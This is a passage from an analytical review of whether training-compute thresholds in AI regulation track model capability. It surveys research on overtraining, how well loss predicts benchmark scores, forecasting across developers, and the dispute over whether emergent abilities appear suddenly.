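The Commission says that developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that compute-optimal training for a model of that size takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/800 as much. A one-billion-parameter model has to train on about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, to reach 10^23 FLOP.

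Developers have a good reason to go so far past the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. A developer who expects many users can reasonably use extra compute to train a small model for longer, a practice known as overtraining.

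An overtrained model has higher loss than a compute-optimal model with the same training compute, and the size of the gap depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters. With the corrected constants, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have about 340 tokens per parameter, and a compute-optimal model could match its loss with roughly half the compute. For the one-billion-parameter model at 10^23 FLOP, the formula implies that a compute-optimal model would need only about a twenty-fifth of the compute. The second estimate is less certain because DeepMind's runs stopped at 500 billion tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains why the range of ratios in the experiments matters. If every run has the same ratio, the size term and the data term shrink at nearly the same rate, and the fit can't separate them.

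Two models on the Commission's list show how this can affect a threshold. One has 3.8 billion parameters, and the other has only 600 million but used more compute because it trained on far more text. The recital's size test would include the larger model and exclude the smaller one, while the 10^23 criterion does the reverse. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.10 for the larger model and 2.27 for the smaller one, so parameter count, not compute, ranks them correctly here. These are only predictions, and the real models had different data and training methods, but the gap is wide and the original constants give the same order.

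Hoffmann and colleagues cite GLaM, a Google mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, as a design that acts like a very large model while needing relatively few operations. Its total parameter count exaggerates its capability, while its FLOP count can understate it, at least compared with a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Some evidence in 2022 suggested that the advantage over dense models shrinks at very large sizes.

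An overtrained small model may therefore cross a legal threshold without being especially capable. A mixture-of-experts model may stay below the threshold even though a dense model would need more compute to match its abilities. The second error is worse for a filter because it misses a capable model.

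## Does lower loss mean better performance on tasks?

Loss matters to regulators only if models with lower loss are also better at tasks like writing software or finding security holes. The second premise of the argument for compute thresholds is that they are, and scaling laws alone can't prove it.

Lower loss should generally go with more skill, because skills help a model predict text. A model that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't, and a model that knows some law will better predict how a judgment continues.

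Loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and any single skill affects only a few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing organic chemistry, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, a large improvement. Its overall loss falls by only 0.0001. In the 2020 compute law, increasing training compute from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers loss by 0.29, almost 3,000 times as much. Two models can therefore have practically the same loss even if only one knows organic chemistry.

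The comparison also depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. ("Downstream" tasks include answering exam questions, as opposed to predicting text.) On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, both groups of models followed the same curve from loss to score when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much better, even where their loss was worse. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the same switch reversed which training collection looked better.

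Loss is a much better guide to task performance when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. The evidence comes from earlier experiments, where the pattern held across different model sizes, designs, training settings and ways of splitting text into tokens. A developer can often keep the data the same when comparing its own models, but a regulator comparing rival companies' models usually can't, since each company trains on its own mixture.

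### Forecasting a score in two steps

Most forecasts of task performance predict loss first. The forecaster trains a series of small models, then fits one curve that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts test score from loss. The second curve is usually S-shaped. A weak model can only guess, so on a test with four options per question, its score stays near 25% even as its loss falls. Once loss falls far enough, the score climbs quickly, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

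The following example uses invented numbers, with C for training compute:

loss = 0.6 + (C / 10^20)^(−0.1)

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(12 × (loss − 1.1)))

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.60 | 25% |
| 10^21 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 10^22 | 1.23 | 38% |
| 10^23 | 1.10 | 62% |
| 10^24 | 1.00 | 83% |
| 10^25 | 0.92 | 93% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a little less than the one before, as usual. The score rises by 2 points, then 11, 24, 21 and 10. On a chart showing only the scores, the steep middle part could look like a sudden jump.

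A forecaster who had trained models only up to 10^21 FLOP would have only the scores 25% and 27%, and could hardly tell where the steep part begins. A small error in the predicted loss can also become a large error in the predicted score. If the loss at 10^23 FLOP turned out to be 1.15 instead of 1.10, the score would be 52% instead of 62%. The same error at 10^20 FLOP would make almost no difference, because the curve is flat there. So forecasts are least reliable where a model is improving fastest, which is probably where a regulator would most want them.

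### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts by a leading developer. The company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the final training run began, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

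They also forecast results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. They fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. To see how this behaves for a single problem, suppose that k is such that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. A pass rate of 10% then becomes 32%, then 56%, then 75%. For this forecast the smaller models had used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended.

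The researchers sorted the problems into six levels of difficulty by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows the results for the third-easiest level, where the forecast was again very accurate. The forecasts for the other levels were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The forecast did not cover the 15 hardest problems. If a small model almost never solves a problem, nobody can measure its pass rate well enough to extrapolate from it. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, although the average follows a smooth curve.

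One task, Hindsight Neglect, went against the trend. It came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. It first sees worked examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. It then gets a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds, such as a winning bet that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5. Taking that bet was a mistake because it loses about $90 on average, but a model that has only learned to equate winning bets with good ones gets this wrong.

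Accuracy on one task fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. OpenAI cited this as an example of how some capabilities remain hard to predict.

These results are good evidence that a developer can forecast some of its own model's abilities. OpenAI controlled the training recipe and could make the small runs resemble the large one, which outsiders can't do. The GPT-4 Technical Report doesn't disclose the model's training compute, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the forecast. It also covers only one test of useful skill in detail.

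### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Academic researchers have tried the same thing on a wider range of tests. Owen (2024) fitted curves from compute to benchmark scores using public models from many developers. Such models also differ in design, training method and data, so Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained their own to control these factors in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections.

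Their target was the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tests. For the step from loss L to this error rate, they used

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. With models that had taken a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. For a smaller model trained on 32 times the usual amount of text, the prediction was off by 3.6%. Single tests were much harder. The table shows how far the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models missed, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

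| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

An average can be predictable even when its parts aren't, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the figure of 0.05% was probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error rose to 10.6%. They had also picked tests on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance. This sensibly avoids measuring noise, but it leaves out the tests that small models can't do.

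Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) got better results for single tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They predicted a model's loss on the correct answers to each test, rather than its loss on general text, and fitted a separate S-curve for each test. They used 16 small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

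On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both large models came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points. The forecasts for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, were about 17% too low. Forecasts tended to be worst on tests where a small model's loss had fluctuated most near the end of its training. The researchers had already excluded two other tests because the results were too noisy.

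Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the numbers of parameters and tokens with their product, training compute. The resulting curves fitted worse on every test. One reason is that a single FLOP figure doesn't reflect overtraining.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using loss. Their formula has the same form as OpenAI's for HumanEval, with an adjustment for guessing. They fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

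Krajewski and colleagues argue that their one-step method does better because errors compound when a forecast has two steps. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with one-step forecasts missing by more than 30 points on average. The two studies are hard to compare. For this test, Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20 and extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, whereas Bhagia's target models were heavily overtrained and used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. A forecast over the shorter range is useful to a developer planning its next run, but less helpful for setting a threshold years ahead.

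### How many tasks follow a clean curve

The strongest evidence against easy forecasting comes partly from the same data as the evidence for it. Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 tests that Gadre's team had run, including those outside the 17-test average. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or shot up abruptly. A smooth average can therefore hide many tasks that behave quite differently, which is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' own statement that single tasks were hard to predict.

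I would be wrong to treat 39% as a general property of language models.

The largest of these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tests were too hard for them. Results also differed between sets of models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in Gadre's models but rose smoothly in a second group. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

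Some of the irregularity may come from poor tuning. Before each run, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to these choices. In experiments with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not see even the scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but it became accurate when they tried 256. They argue that the problem is worse for forecasts of task performance, which involve more stages of training and many different tests. If so, some of the irregular tasks would look regular in better experiments, though nobody knows how many.

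Forecasters can also use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts a model's score on a test from its earlier scores on that test and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-curves. This supports the view that averaging the loss throws away useful information. But the method needs scores from earlier in training, so a regulator can't use it to predict what a model will do before the run starts.

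### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point where performance stops being predictable. They tested five families of open models on widely used multiple-choice tests and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

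1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of all the text that could come next.
2. The researchers keep only the answers on offer and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model's choice is the answer with the highest probability, and it is either right or wrong.

At each step, they calculated the correlation between the result for each question and training compute within a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step, but for only about 40% after the second. The third step weakened the correlation further.

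A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends partly on how it spreads probability across the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it gets the question wrong. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so forecasting the score also requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong answer changes as compute grows.

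These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because a model gets a question wrong whenever any wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Using a score that gives partial credit for probabilities didn't help much either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, so forecasting both may be possible. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

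This explanation applies to multiple-choice tests. A task such as writing a working program has no fixed list of wrong answers, so failures to predict performance on it need a different explanation. The finding partly supports compute thresholds, because it suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from the tests and that the underlying ability may improve more steadily. But officials who rely on published test scores will still be using scores that are hard to predict.

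### Models from different developers

A legal threshold applies to every developer, so the premise also has to hold across developers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied this without training any new models. They collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in the same way.

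They then looked for a few underlying factors that could account for all the scores. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three factors explained about 97%. Within a family, this general factor S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

Compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family. But θ and ν differ between families, because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Suppose two families both have a θ of 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, but ν is 0.5 higher in one. That family needs about a third as much compute as the other to reach the same capability. An official who knew only the FLOP counts of two models from different families couldn't tell which was more capable.

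Ruan and colleagues still made good predictions across model families by replacing compute with the measured capability factors. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tests, which involve carrying out tasks over several steps. They needed GPT-4's scores on simpler tests for this, but not its compute. Their success therefore supports the idea of a general capability more than it supports compute as a measure of it.

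In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models perform at each amount of pretraining compute. They used results from about 7,000 model versions, most with some post-training, to estimate the score that 98% of models stay at or below. This boundary was an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

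The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against those from the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where the curve kept rising over time. Averaged over all six tests and the different bands of compute, the share differed from 98% by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Taking compute into account therefore reduced the error, but 2.2 points is not small when only 2% of models should lie above the curve.

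Compute predicted the scores of individual models less well. Among models without post-training, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts raw performance. Potential may be more useful for a filter, because a regulator wants to know how capable a model could become after someone improves it. But the boundary describes the models in the sample, and a new training method could raise it.

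Developers also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It attributes 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to their large and growing compute, and 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to the company that built them. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others, a much larger factor than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. These differences in efficiency matter less at the frontier, where growth in compute has far outweighed other factors.

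A broad index of capability would allow a more direct test. Epoch AI found that models tend to rank similarly on different benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of them. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Epoch AI uses this finding to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. The method assumes nothing about how capability depends on compute, so comparing the index with compute wouldn't be circular.

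The ideal test would rank all the models released within a few months by compute and by index score, then compare the two rankings, but some of the data are missing. In replies to questions about Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, contributors noted that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that the index covers small models less thoroughly. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the expected upward trend on two benchmarks but had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked compute estimates. Newer models in the comparison also beat older ones trained with the same compute.

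Even with complete data, a high correlation could mislead. When models span five powers of ten in compute, the ranking mostly reflects the difference between tiny models and huge ones. The leading models of a given year may differ in compute by a factor of only three or four, and a difference in efficiency can easily outweigh that. Compute is therefore much better for separating a 10^22 FLOP model from a 10^25 FLOP model than for ranking two models close to a threshold.

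### Dangerous skills

For a law meant to prevent cyberattacks or the spread of weapons, lower loss has to mean better performance on the skills those activities require. Few researchers have tested this. The forecasts by OpenAI, Gadre, Bhagia and Krajewski cover subjects such as school science, common sense, reading, mathematics and short programs. Forecasts of scores on hacking tests are rare. The agent tasks in Ruan and colleagues' study are closer to what regulators worry about, but the researchers predicted those results from other test scores.

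Dangerous skills are also likely to be harder to forecast than performance on the usual benchmarks. A small model will fail almost every time at a task like breaking into a well-defended network, so its results give a forecaster very little to extrapolate from. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the hardest HumanEval problems and left them out of its forecasts. Specialised skills depend on specialised data, and two companies with equal compute may train on very different amounts of it. Later training, particularly reinforcement learning, can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

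The best reply is that dangerous skills probably depend on the same general capability as other skills. If one factor explains most of the variation across ordinary tests, a model that is much better at programming and science will probably also be better at harmful uses of them. This is a reasonable argument for expecting danger to increase with compute, but it isn't enough to set a specific threshold, because it doesn't show how much compute a model needs before it can do a particular dangerous thing.

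Lower loss predicts average performance across many tasks better than it predicts performance on a single task. Within one developer's training recipe, lower loss reliably goes with better average performance, and researchers can often forecast the improvement to within a few points. The relationship is looser between developers, but it is strong enough to separate models that differ greatly in compute. For a single task, researchers can rely on it only if someone has checked that task with similar models. For dangerous skills, it is mostly an extrapolation from ordinary skills, which can justify testing models above a compute threshold but can't replace the tests.

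## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Abilities are hardest to forecast when every model so far has lacked them. In 2022, two papers collected cases in which larger models succeeded at tasks that smaller ones had failed, and argued that language models gain some abilities abruptly. If so, a regulator who knows a model's training compute and loss could still be surprised by what it can do.

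*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that loss falls predictably with scale while performance on a specific task can change abruptly. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The paper also cites Gopher's results on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model scored 60%.

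They compare the contrast between smooth loss and abrupt scores to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

### What counts as emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. These are some of their cases:

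| Ability | Model | Training compute when scores left chance level (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Flat scores on a benchmark can mislead, because they may still rise with more training compute. On Word in Context, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers thought its design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

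Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability needs a fixed amount of compute. They list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, although GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had failed with more parameters and more training compute. They suggest better data and some design changes as possible reasons. They also mention InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model whose answers people rated above those of much larger models after it was trained further on human feedback. So the figures in the table describe particular models from 2020 to 2022, and a developer with better data, model design or training methods could reach the same abilities with less compute.

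### The choice of metric

Wei and colleagues also noted that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can hide gradual progress. On six tasks where an ability seemed to emerge suddenly, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling as small models got larger, even though their scores stayed flat.

In 2023, three Stanford researchers developed this point into a rival explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. (Schaeffer later led the 2024 study of multiple-choice scores.) Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, that the answer has m tokens, and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

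exact-match score ≈ p^m

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the exact-match score from about 0.11 to 0.60, while an equal increase from 0.50 to 0.65 leaves the score close to zero.

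Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The GPT-3 models that the Stanford researchers could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even gradual improvement between the last two would look like a single step.

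If the answers in the addition example have three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the formula converts the scores to a per-digit accuracy of at most 22% for models below 6 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. The largest model is 13 times the size of the 13-billion model, so the improvement looks more gradual than sudden.

Schaeffer and his coauthors tested their explanation in three ways. They first had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that this measure improved smoothly. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model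 did better than chance.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two of its 39 main metrics: exact match and ordinary multiple-choice grading, which gives no partial credit. The 92% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics. As a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and found that the jumps disappeared.

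The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a set correctly.

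These tests show that scoring can create a jump, and that it probably created many of the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

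### Jumps that matter or persist

One reply is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the measure that matters in many practical and policy settings may be one that jumps. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish about 61%. That is a large and real change for anyone who uses the agent or has to defend against it, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

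Other critics doubt that the smooth measures are the right ones. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but token edit distance treats the answer as nearly right because only one digit needs correcting. They also object that some of the Stanford charts look smooth partly because they use a logarithmic axis, which compresses a rise in accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100% into a small space.

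Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. The translation example is weak because the jump was in BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference version. The Stanford paper's appendix shows that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

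Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the mathematics test GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

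Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, for which lower is better. The turning point remained with both. The Brier score improved before the turning point, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. This means the models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning anything about which answer was right.

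Scores began to rise once loss fell below 2.2, but the rise was gradual. Frequent measurements would have shown an observer the start of the improvement and left some time to react. Someone who tested only finished models, each ten times larger than the one before, might have missed it.

Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with lower pretraining loss, whatever their size. Regulators can't take a number from this definition, because a loss of 2.2 on the paper's mixture of text doesn't show at what loss another company's model would gain the same ability.

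### Early warning from fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues asked whether they could predict the turning point using only models that still score at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. With more examples, the ability appears in even weaker models.

They described the score as a function of loss L:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

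The score stays at a floor, B, until loss falls below a turning point, E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A as loss falls further. The researchers took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of pretraining, and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. They fitted a curve showing how E changed with the number of examples, then extended it down to the handful in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

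On all four tests, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 loss of the true one. The researchers then left out the better-trained copies to see how early the prediction would still work.

| Test | Extra training compute the forecast could look ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, a test of grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, a forecast that extends over a 4.3-fold increase in compute gives about eleven months' warning, and one that extends over a 1.9-fold increase gives about five. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores over a thousandfold increase in compute, but left out the hardest problems.

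The GSM8K result is a little less solid than it looks, because one forecast made from better-trained models narrowly missed. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems that Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger Llama 2 model to test this. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there, and they warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

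### Luck in training

Researchers normally train one model at each size, because large training runs are expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

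The chance that a model landed in the successful group rose fairly gradually with its size. This rise can look like a jump if a laboratory trains only one model at each size. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The laboratory might well see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability needs a model of the third size. Another laboratory, using different random seeds, might conclude that it needs the second or the fourth.

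The scoring method doesn't explain the split, which remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a smooth measure based on loss. They also found it in versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model after resetting part of each version and training it further with 80 different seeds. When MMLU-style questions made up 10% of the training text, some runs of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored at or above the guessing level of 25%. The larger model consistently reached that level. Training loss, the measure that scaling laws predict, showed no such split, so two runs could have similar loss but different abilities.

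The runs that failed on MMLU had mostly not learned the answer format, so the split is less dramatic than it sounds. All these models were small, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times. If the finding holds for frontier models, training compute determines only the probability that a model has a given ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the model. They studied Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs using different random seeds at each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied by seed, but it came earlier on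 average in larger models. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the repetition task.

The jump came when the model learned which parts of the preceding text to attend to. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, it has to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Baherwani and colleagues took these attention patterns from the copy of the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, which restored most of the missing performance. This is good evidence of a real and sudden internal change, at least for tiny models and very simple skills. But it concerns jumps during a single training run, while most of the earlier dispute was about differences between finished models.

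Other recent evidence is mixed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several smooth measures during training. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others in which models were trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and the break also appeared in the loss. However, the survey reports that Sun and Wang examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps. That result is hard to interpret, because if each family of models gains an ability at a different size, a curve fitted to all of them will be gradual even if every family improves suddenly.

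Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still disputed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests testing a claim of emergence by checking whether the jump remains when researchers change the metric, change the prompt, and analyze easy and hard questions separately, and whether they can find a mechanism behind it. Few of the abilities on Wei's list have passed all of these checks.

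### Smoothness, forecasting and knowing what to measure

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether performance improves smoothly, whether anyone could have forecast it, and whether anyone knew to measure it.

Smooth improvement doesn't guarantee that a jump can be predicted. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved smoothly on their six tasks, but could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Small errors in predicted per-token accuracy also become larger errors in the exact-match score. In the ten-token example, a per-token accuracy of 0.93 gives an exact-match score of 0.48, and 0.97 gives 0.74. The Stanford paper explained jumps that had already happened, which is easier than predicting when the next one will come. A jump can also be predicted without a smooth curve, since Snell and colleagues predicted turning points on curves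 that were flat and then bent.

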